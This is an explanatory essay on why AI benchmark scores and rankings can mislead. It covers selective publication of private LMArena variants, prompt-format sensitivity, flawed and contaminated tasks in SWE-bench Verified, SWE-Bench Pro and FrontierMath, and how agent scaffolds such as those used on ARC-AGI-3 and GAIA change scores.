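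In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulated gains reflected an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. It estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes come in. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, a standard deviation is about 6 points, and the best of 50 equal variants should score a little over two standard deviations, or about 14 points, above average. LMArena also pointed out that the intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so their scores were within the expected noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the better result.

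Much of the disagreement is about whether the variants really differ. If they do, private testing helps a developer find the one that voters like best, and that advantage remains after new votes arrive. LMArena considers this good because a benchmark should help people find the best model. Singh and colleagues consider it unfair to developers who enter only one version. In their simulation, a weaker family of models can finish above a stronger one if only the weaker family gets several tries. LMArena replied that any developer could test several variants, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

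A variant can also do well with voters for reasons that don't carry over to other uses. Meta's Llama 4 entry in April 2025 was an "experimental" version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this model for human preference. LMArena then added the publicly released version as a separate entry. Training on Arena data can help too. When Singh and colleagues raised its share of the training mix from zero to 70%, a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena answered that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

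Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test models privately and withdraw them. If a developer releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. This should remove most of the luck from the score. The rules don't include the public limit on the number of variants or the permanent publication of every result that Singh and colleagues asked for.

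### The same questions in 26 configurations

Even a gap far too large to be chance can depend on how the evaluator ran the test. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open-weight models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions from four older benchmarks (ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA) in 26 configurations. In 24 of them, the model wrote its answer, with the configurations combining six option orders and four prompt formats. In the other two, the evaluator took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its answer. Published evaluations use each of these methods.

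Four different models came first in at least one configuration:

| Model | Rank in the standard configuration | Configurations won | Median lead, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 1 | 16 | 181.5 |
| qwen3-14b | 6 | 8 | 98.5 |
| llama3.3-70b | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| mixtral-8x7b | 11 | 1 | 3 |

The last two wins are within noise, and removing TruthfulQA reduces the number of winners to three. The other two are harder to dismiss. When Parupudi labeled the options with digits instead of letters and changed nothing else, qwen3-14b replaced gemma4-31b in first place in all six option orders.

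In the standard configuration, gemma4-31b beat llama3.3-70b by 4.8 points, which is nearly six standard errors even without pairing. Yet llama3.3-70b scored higher in 8 of the 26 configurations. A standard error accounts for chance in which items are on the test and, with repeated runs, for randomness in the answers. It doesn't account for the choice of configuration, so adding more questions wouldn't have shown that the ranking depends on it.

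Parupudi goes further and argues that neighboring models are tied on the questions they answer "stably", meaning that each model is right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26. Five of the 11 neighboring pairs had identical results on these questions. But only 72 to 336 questions per pair passed this filter, and two models differ on a question only if one always gets it right and the other always gets it wrong. This would be rare for models of similar strength even if one were somewhat better, so the ties are weak evidence that the models are equally capable.

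The study also can't distinguish wrong answers from answers the grading program couldn't read. A model that scores badly with digit labels may know the answer but write it in an unexpected form. That would still be a problem for the leaderboard, but the low score would be weak evidence about the model's knowledge.

The 12 models had 3 billion to 70 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Parupudi tested only multiple-choice questions and doesn't claim that effects of this size extend to frontier proprietary models. The effects may be smaller in newer models. In Epoch AI's experience, the prompt usually matters little for modern reasoning models on simple tests like GPQA Diamond. It matters more on agent tasks, where the scaffold and token limits can also change the models' order.

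A standard error also doesn't account for problems with how a model is hosted. When Epoch AI ran open models through different hosting companies, some companies returned empty or cut-off answers, and this affected newer models more than established ones. One host never received the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

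## Whether the test items measure the skill they name

Even a lead that is too large to be chance and holds up under every prompt format may not show which model is better at the skill the benchmark is named for. A coding benchmark measures coding only if correct code passes, incorrect code fails, and the model has to work out the fix instead of remembering it. In 2026 OpenAI audited two widely used coding benchmarks and found that many of their tasks don't meet these conditions.

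### Tests that fail correct code

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI checked whether the remaining tasks were too hard for the models or were flawed. The company picked out 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged.

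The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, which is 82 tasks:

- *Narrow tests*, in 49 tasks, demand a particular implementation that the task description doesn't ask for.
- *Wide tests*, in 26 tasks, check for features that the description leaves out.
- Another 7 tasks had miscellaneous problems.

One narrow test comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user complained that pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws diagrams of a program, ignored type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds). The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, though the user never mentioned it. A model that writes the same logic under any other name gets an import error and scores zero.

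A task from SymPy shows the other kind of flaw, in which the tests check for fixes that the task description doesn't mention. A user reported that the function `nthroot_mod`, which finds numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder when divided by *p*, missed the answer 0 in some cases. The programmer who fixed this also fixed two other issues in the same pull request, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

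These flaws remained after the 2024 screening, in which three developers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5–10% for the benchmark, but the 82 tasks alone make up 16.4% of it. Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### The highest score a sound solution can reach

If no model can pass the 82 flawed tasks by ordinary means, the highest possible score is

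$$\frac{500 - 82}{500} = 83.6\%$$

The top score at the time, 80.9%, means the leading model solved 404 or 405 tasks. If all of those were sound, it had only about 13 sound tasks left to solve. The remaining 2.7 points are less than the margin of error for a single score at that level, which is about 3.4 points either way. So the benchmark was close to saturated even with a top score of 80.9%.

The ceiling is approximate because models can sometimes pass a flawed task. A model may happen to choose the name `get_annotation`, or it may have memorized the name. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82, models could pass at least 449 of the 500 tasks, and the ceiling rises to about 90%. But OpenAI gives 59.4% as a minimum, and any flaws that the reviewers missed could lower the ceiling.

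Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, argues that even a test that models fully solve on its release day is informative, because it shows what they can now do. Burnham cites GPQA as a test that lasted. It came out in late 2023 and, by Burnham's estimate, was not really saturated until two years later.

### Fixes that models remember

Contamination is a model's exposure to test items or their answers before or during the test. Models with the right tools can sometimes find answers during the test, but the audit was about exposure in training. SWE-bench is prone to that kind of exposure because its issues and fixes come from public code that many developers use as training data.

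OpenAI first saw signs of this in its own models. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and the model then implemented it. It may have learned this from Django's release notes rather than from the fix itself, and an experienced Django programmer might know it too. Either way, such knowledge helps only with changes that somebody has already made.

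The company then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 was given the task, the human fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. One AI judge rated how much new detail the other model produced. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't disclosed too much in its questions.

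All three models had memorized parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 produced the exact code change for a Django issue from a fragment of the issue's text. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, along with the four lines of code below it. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and the new rule for validating usernames when given only the task's ID.

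These examples show that contamination reached models from three developers. They don't show how much it raised any model's score, because OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks each model could recall. A model might also recall a fix under persistent questioning but not use it in a normal run, or benefit from having seen a fix it can't recite.

Earlier work suggests that similarity to training data can have a large effect on scores. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The study found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the items most and least similar to their training data. Difficulty may explain some of the gap, since common kinds of problem are probably easier as well as more frequent in training data.

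Contamination makes narrow tests worse because, when a test requires a name that the description leaves out, remembering the original fix is one of the few ways to pass. As models solve more of the sound tasks, a larger share of any further gain has to come from tasks like these. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model that could reproduce a complete fix verbatim.

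### The replacement had flaws too

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, but its builders also drew them automatically from the history of existing code. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

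This time an automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate each flagged task several times, and a researcher, who made the final decisions, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The true figure could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged.

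The leading model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but the pipeline counted only 531 sound ones. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the pipeline's count, or at least 105 by the engineers' count.

Some of those passes are explained by what OpenAI calls low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. But the pipeline gave this label to only 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks, and the engineers judged it the main problem in 9.4%, or about 69. That leaves at least 26 to 36 passes on tasks with some other flaw. In those cases, the model may have guessed the hidden requirements from the surrounding code or remembered the fix.

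It matters which way a flaw pushes the score:

| Flaw | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Tests demand unstated details or features | Lowers them |
| The description points to the wrong behavior | Lowers them |
| The answer key is wrong | Lowers them |
| Tests check too little | Raises them |
| The model has seen the answer | Raises them |

Flaws that lower scores are the main worry in safety decisions, but for a company deciding whether to trust a model's patches, the greater risk is a test that passes bad code. A maintainer may still reject a patch that passes good tests. The February audit started from tasks that o3 often failed, so it could find mostly flaws that lower scores. It did not check whether the other 362 tasks were too easy to pass.

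FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, had wrong answer keys. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the final count at 42% of the benchmark. On June 12, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

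An error can also be in the problem's wording rather than in the answer key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier case in which a public sample problem was worded incorrectly, and several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written.

### Why a ranking can survive bad items

The models may still be in the right order despite these problems. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes the best case for leaderboards in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Hardt accepts most of the standard complaints about benchmarks, including that scores don't carry over from one dataset to another. Model rankings often do carry over, though, and Hardt considers them the main scientific product of benchmarks.

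A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let $f$ be the fraction of flawed items, $\theta_i$ model $i$'s pass rate on sound items, and $m_i$ its pass rate on flawed ones. Its score is

$$s_i = (1-f)\,\theta_i + f\,m_i$$

and the gap between models A and B is

$$s_A - s_B = (1-f)(\theta_A - \theta_B) + f(m_A - m_B)$$

If both models pass flawed items at the same rate, the last term is zero, so the flaws shrink the gap between the models but don't change their order. With 16.4% of items flawed, a 3-point lead on the sound items becomes a 2.5-point lead on the leaderboard.

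The classic evidence is from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. The 10,000 new images came from the same website and a similar period, and hired workers checked the labels. Every model was less accurate on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The accuracy of the model that did best on the old test fell from 83% to 72%.

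The order hardly changed, though. A model's new accuracy was close to

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

with both in percent, so a 1-point lead on the old test became a lead of about 1.1 points on the new one. This is evidence against the obvious suspicion, that years of competition had produced models fitted to the old images. If that were so, the newest models should have lost the most, but they tended to lose slightly less. Recht and colleagues could almost exactly recover the old accuracies by keeping only the easiest new images, so they concluded that the new test was simply a bit harder.

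The replication is good evidence that large gaps between models persist on a new test, but not that the top model stays first. The model ranked first on the old test came third on the new one, and the fourth-ranked model came first. Those two had been only 0.4 points apart, and both scored 72.2% on the new images. AlexNet, which scored far lower, ranked 64th on both tests.

Hardt's group went further with ImageNot, a dataset with as many images and categories as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. Its images come from a web crawl and were not carefully labeled by people. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, well-known model designs ranked in exactly the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. The group also proved that a ranking can be correct even when labels are noisy. That is reassuring because *Pervasive Label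 Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimates that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong.

Some newer evidence suggests that model rankings change little when flawed test items are corrected or weaker ones removed. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the FrontierMath correction but rankings stayed broadly similar. *Benchmark^2* (2026) kept only the 35% of items that it rated best. The new rankings agreed with the old ones at 0.93 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the items it kept were also in the full test.

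### When models have prepared differently

The image models were all trained on the same photographs, and in the ImageNot experiment the researchers even trained every design from scratch on the new data. Language models are trained on different text collections, which are usually secret, so some are better prepared for a test than others. Hardt thinks this threatens rankings as well as scores, because a worse model may have "simply crammed better for the test".

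A little memorization can reverse a close ranking. In the example above, model A had a 2.5-point lead after allowing for the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If model B has memorized enough to pass 13 more of the 82 flawed tasks than A, it gains 2.6 points and takes first place. GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible tasks, so a difference of 13 between two models is quite plausible.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish contamination from "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of the kind of test a model will face. For example, a developer might include many multiple-choice questions in the training data without including any from the test. They don't consider this cheating, but the practice makes models hard to compare.

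One study compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, around the time developers began reporting that they trained models on tasks similar to those in the benchmarks. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, using about 100,000 examples for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K. The differences fell to about half a point and were no longer statistically significant.

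Memorized questions could have produced the original lead, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Evaluators usually score these by which answer the model assigns the highest probability, and newer models had no clear advantage when scored this way. They had a large advantage when the researchers listed the same answers as lettered options, as MMLU does. The questions were the same in both versions, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice tests in general.

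Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same treatment to 61 models on 24 benchmarks. Without the extra training, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52 on Kendall's tau, so they put roughly 76% of model pairs in the same order. With it, average agreement rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs, and it improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Agreement between NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

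This makes rankings more reliable, but they then measure what Zhang and colleagues call a model's "potential", meaning how well it does after training for the task. They agree that ordinary testing remains useful for judging a model as it is. An advantage that comes from preparation still matters to someone who will use a model without further training, provided it carries over to their own work. The models in the study had at most 14 billion parameters and most of the tests were multiple-choice, so the result may not hold for today's largest models on agent tasks. Outsiders also can't freely retrain most of the proprietary models at the top of leaderboards.

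The extra training also introduces a new arbitrary choice, the dataset to train on. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small math model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. Its accuracy on the benchmark MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one example with an answer. The model practices on that example to learn the format, then on the test questions themselves. It never sees the answer key and is instead rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. In published results, specially trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. After Wang and Heckel gave all the models this practice, including the original, the lead almost vanished. Models did nearly as well on a half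 of the test they hadn't practiced on, which suggests that contamination explains little of the effect. One version, which had learned from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead, so familiarity with the kind of test doesn't explain every lead.

Even a sound ranking may not hold for other kinds of tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared how models ranked on tests of common sense with how they ranked on practical tasks. Models typically moved six or seven places between the two rankings, and the two top-three lists had little overlap.

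### Private items, new items and audit trails

Keeping the items secret is the most direct defense against contamination, but it also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, and its own review found errors on this scale only about a year and a half later.

AI developers sometimes have access to private test items. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to a subset of the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* admits that many contributors had not known the details of this sponsorship. Epoch AI now withholds some problems from OpenAI, which makes a rough check for unfair advantage possible. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 hardest problems and their solutions. GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 in at least one of two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had not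 seen. It solved a higher proportion of the unseen problems than of the others, so there is no sign of an unfair advantage, though eight problems are very few to judge by.

Another approach is to use items that are newer than the models. LiveCodeBench records the date of each coding problem, so an evaluator can select only problems that came out after a model's training data ends. This rules out memory of the exact problem, but not practice on very similar ones. If a model scores 12 points lower on new problems than on old ones, contamination is one explanation, but the new problems may also be harder, which is why the ImageNet models lost about as much on new images. A drop is stronger evidence of contamination when it is much larger than other models' drops on the same new items.

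A model cannot recall the answer to an unsolved problem, because nobody has written one yet. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes 68 open mathematics problems for which the program Lean can check any proposed proof. Most skills have no comparable tool for checking answers, and even here the grading is reliable only if the Lean version of each problem matches the original. Epoch took 50 of the Lean versions from an existing Google project, had AI write the other 18, and warns that errors may remain.

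Ganhotra wants a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would also publish how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which hidden details the tests require, what the publisher did about leaks, and how uncertain the result is. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would report a second score for that part. The rule would also cover companies' internal tests. For instance, OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its internal benchmark Expert-SWE but did not disclose what is in it.

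Neither of OpenAI's coding audits meets this standard, because the company did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. With those verdicts, anyone who had the models' results could rank the models again on the sound tasks alone and see whether Hardt's defense holds for SWE-bench. The FrontierMath correction comes closer, since Epoch published new scores and kept the old version available for comparison.

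Leaks of test items into training data are harder for outsiders to check. Most developers publish no figures on the overlap, and nobody else can measure it without the training data, as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. Developers can check their own data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact copies, near copies and tasks with the same meaning. Checking for the same meaning matters because a reworded duplicate may share no phrases with the original, as *Soft Contamination* explains. But the comparison doesn't cover all the data used in the underlying model's earlier training.

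The choice of which tasks to audit can also favor one model over others. The 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified all came from a list of tasks that o3 did not reliably solve. If they were removed, o3 would lose few passes, while a rival that had solved some of them would lose those passes. A fairer audit would start from tasks that models from several developers had failed, plus a random sample of tasks that they had passed.

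## How agent scaffolds change a model's score

Even when a benchmark's items are sound, changing a model's scaffold can raise or lower its score on agent tasks by dozens of points. If two models are tested with different scaffolds, a reader can't tell how much of the gap between their scores comes from the models.

### What a scaffold controls

A scaffold controls at least five things that can raise or lower a score:

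- *The prompt.* Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, used prompts that tell the model to return only the bare answer, so that it doesn't lose points over formatting. A prompt can also do harm, for instance by committing the model to a bad plan.
- *The tools.* A search tool can supply a fact the model doesn't know, while a badly described tool can waste its turns.
- *Memory.* A model that can see its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work out the same thing twice, though it may also hold on to an early mistake.
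- *Long histories.* A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When the record of a task outgrows the window, the scaffold can drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. Both can lose details the model needs later. If the scaffold does neither, the request may fail. In Starace's study, 33 attempts ran into this error, 27 of them with the same model and scaffold.
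- *The stopping rule.* Some scaffolds stop after a fixed number of actions. Others stop when a second call to the model approves the answer. Stopping early loses tasks the model would have finished, and a lenient check lets wrong answers through.

### The ARC-AGI-3 games

The clearest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and has a few controls, such as direction keys or clicking on a cell. The player must experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

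The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes, while thinking is free. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets a human baseline $h$ for each level, which is roughly the median number of actions among first-time players who completed it. A model that completes the level in $a$ actions gets

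$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

and a level it doesn't complete scores zero. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model completed. The total is the average over all games.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions, and a model completes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions. Those levels score 100%, 25% and 6.25%, so the game scores

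$$\frac{1(1) + 2(0.25) + 3(0.0625)}{1+2+3+4+5} = 11.25\%$$

The model finished three of the five levels and scored 11%. The formula squares the ratio, so doubling the number of actions cuts a level's score to a quarter. A model can therefore lose many points if its scaffold discards what it has learned, even on levels it eventually completes.

### Why ARC Prize began without a custom scaffold

ARC Prize originally planned to use no harness on its official leaderboard. In the prompt, it told the model only that it was playing a game, that it should win, and how to reply. Each reply carried over to the next turn, and the model had no added tools. The four frontier models tested at launch scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the semi-private games.

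ARC Prize wanted to measure how well a model handles a problem that nobody has prepared it for. A custom scaffold could spoil that measurement. As an extreme example, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, which requires no intelligence from a model.

It also hired researchers to build general scaffolds using three public games, then tested them on the rest. With a scaffold from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as clear evidence that scaffolds built around known games don't carry over to new ones, but two games are too few to show how often that happens. The 97.1% score shows that the model could read the grid and play well through the existing interface, so its 0% without the scaffold was a failure of elicitation.

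### The two settings that tripled a score

Even a setup with no custom scaffold must set what the model remembers between turns. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI was suspicious because the same model had completed the video game Pokémon FireRed, so it examined this part of the setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 29, 2026) describes two problems.

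First, Sol writes its reasoning in private messages before each visible reply, and the official scaffold deleted those messages after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and the short notes that went with them, but not to that reasoning, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

The second was rolling truncation, in which the scaffold dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol then also lost its early experiments. In a game without instructions, those may be the only record of what a control does.

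OpenAI reran the public games, retaining Sol's reasoning and using compaction instead of truncation. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

Because the score squares efficiency, Sol's score could triple without Sol completing three times as many levels. Completing the same levels with 41% fewer actions would have raised the score by about as much. In practice, Sol also completed levels it had failed before. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. OpenAI was also testing its own model and had an interest in the result, but the explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's later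 tests support it.

### GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both ways on the semi-private games. Its standard scaffold lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" uses OpenAI's own features to retain the model's hidden reasoning and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost of each run:

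| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two most quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When the setting is held constant, the adapter adds 36 points at max effort and 45 at high. It is also cheaper in every row. Among the games that Astra solved with both scaffolds at the same effort setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

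With the adapter, Astra scored higher with reasoning effort set to "none" than it did at "max" with the standard scaffold. Effort made little difference with the adapter, where scores were already close to the ceiling. With the standard scaffold, scores varied by 45 points across effort levels, and "none" beat "low" by almost 18 points. "None" may have done better because a model with private reasoning turned off does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard scaffold can preserve. But ARC Prize didn't test this, and its policy is to use a single run, so some of the difference could be chance.

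Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% as though both came from the same setup. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW admits that it made this mistake in its own launch coverage. Sol's score came from the standard scaffold, and Astra scored 62.7% with that scaffold, which is still a very large improvement.

Sol's 38.3% isn't comparable with any score in the table either, because it comes from the public games. ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the semi-private ones in *ARC-AGI-3*, but its current policy describes them as harder and says to expect higher scores on the semi-private set. With the standard scaffold, however, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. A score on one set therefore can't be reliably converted into a score on the other.

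Custom scaffolds have produced even larger gains on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report 95.35% for Sol in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, using a scaffold that has the model write and test a program for each game's rules. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar result for Claude Opus 5. Both scaffolds let the model run code, which changes the task as well as the model's memory.

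### The case for each scaffold

ARC Prize keeps the standard scaffold because it gives every model the same minimal interface. If each provider used its own software, a higher score might be due to the provider's engineers rather than the model. The foundation also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down. And the standard scaffold makes it easier to tell strong models apart, because scores with the adapter are so close to 100%.

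OpenAI argues for using the provider's scaffold because its models are trained to work with their past reasoning available and run the same way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. If an evaluator removes that reasoning, the test measures how the model performs under a condition that it wasn't trained for and that users of those products don't face.

The foundation's original objection to scaffolds is also weaker here. Nobody designed retained reasoning or compaction to win puzzle games, and as TNW points out, any developer can use them. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that providers would build the best general ideas from scaffolds into their products. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

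The provider adapter also has problems as a basis for comparison. Outsiders can't see the reasoning it carries forward. Each provider's features work differently, so a table of adapter scores compares whole systems rather than models alone. And a company that runs the model through another firm's agent software may not get the same performance.

ARC Prize now reports both results and labels each one, because they measure different things. The standard result compares models using the same minimal interface, and the adapter result measures how well a model does with the features its provider built for it.

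Neither setting is neutral, because a scaffold that is the same for every model can't suit them all equally well. Deleting private reasoning lowers the score only slightly for a model that writes thorough notes in its visible replies, but a lot for one whose reasoning is mostly private. The adapter favors providers with good memory features.

The December results show how much this matters for a ranking. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these scores:

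| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the standard scaffold, Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points. A leaderboard that ranked models by their best score would put it last of the three, because it has no adapter score here. Astra leads Argon by 20.5 points with the standard scaffold and by 2.5 with the adapter. Neither had much room left to improve with the adapter, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the two are nearly equal.

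### When the scaffold reverses the order

To separate the effects of models and scaffolds, an evaluator has to run every model with every scaffold. Starace did this in June 2026 with five models and three scaffolds on GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and used 53 Level 1 tasks and 86 harder Level 2 tasks, with three attempts at each task and reasoning mode off.

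The first scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between thinking and acting. The second, planner-actor-rater, has the model plan, carry out the plan, and review the answer, returning to planning if the answer fails the review. The third, planner-then-executor, has the model write a complete plan without tools and then follow it from a fresh prompt.

The largest difference was 28 points on Level 2, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 55.8% with ReAct and 83.7% with planner-actor-rater. These scores leave out attempts that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the difference is 14 points. ReAct also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor, so the loop may not explain the whole difference.

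The other two scaffolds, planner-then-executor and planner-actor-rater, had identical tools. With the faulty attempts left out, Opus 4.7 scored within about a point on both, so its 28-point difference could come largely from the tools. But the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 26 points lower on Level 2 with planner-then-executor than with planner-actor-rater, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher. These two differences are better evidence that the structure of the loop matters, and that the same structure can help one model and hurt another.

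Starace's results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Level 2 show how this can reverse a ranking. Each cell gives the correct answers out of 258 attempts:

| Scaffold | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Planner-actor-rater | 201 (77.9%) | 194 (75.2%) |
| Planner-then-executor | 212 (82.2%) | 222 (86.0%) |

GPT-5.5 leads by 7 answers in the first row, and Gemini leads by 10 in the second. If changing the scaffold added the same amount to every model, the gap would be the same in both rows. The difference between the gaps is the interaction:

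$$(201 - 194) - (212 - 222) = 17$$

or 6.6 percentage points. Because of the interaction, no single correction for the scaffold could turn one row into the other. A leaderboard that tested GPT-5.5 with the second scaffold and Gemini with the first would show a 7-point lead for GPT-5.5, larger than its lead in either row.

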